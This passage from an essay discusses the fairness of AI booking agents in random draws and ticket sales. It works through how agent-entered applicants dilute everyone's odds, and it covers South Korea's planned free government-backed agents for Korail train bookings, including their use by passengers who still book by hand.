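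In a random draw, speed doesn't help, so an agent that enters its user once gives her the same chance as anyone else. But agents can still change the odds by making it easier to enter, which brings in more people. Suppose a shop offers ten free trial places and 100 people fill in the form themselves, so each has a 10% chance. If agents then enter 300 people who wouldn't have bothered, everyone's chance falls to 2.5%. Nobody has entered twice or gone ahead of anyone. If the shop allows agents, the first 100 applicants just have more rivals, but if it bans agents, those applicants can object that the other 300 are in the draw only because they broke a rule that the first 100 kept.

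Sellers can change the custom openly, and South Korea's government-backed agents may do this for train tickets. The plan is to offer them to every citizen free and without usage limits. Pressian reports that Korail's service should make booking easier for older and visually impaired passengers, who are among those most disadvantaged when people race to book by hand. If it works, some passengers will no longer gain an advantage by ignoring a rule and using an agent.

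Even then, some people will keep booking by hand because they have no smartphone or don't trust an AI with their card. They would have little reason to complain about a passenger who used the service Korail gave her. If they could no longer get a seat on a holiday train, they should complain to Korail, which could set aside some seats for sale at the ticket office.
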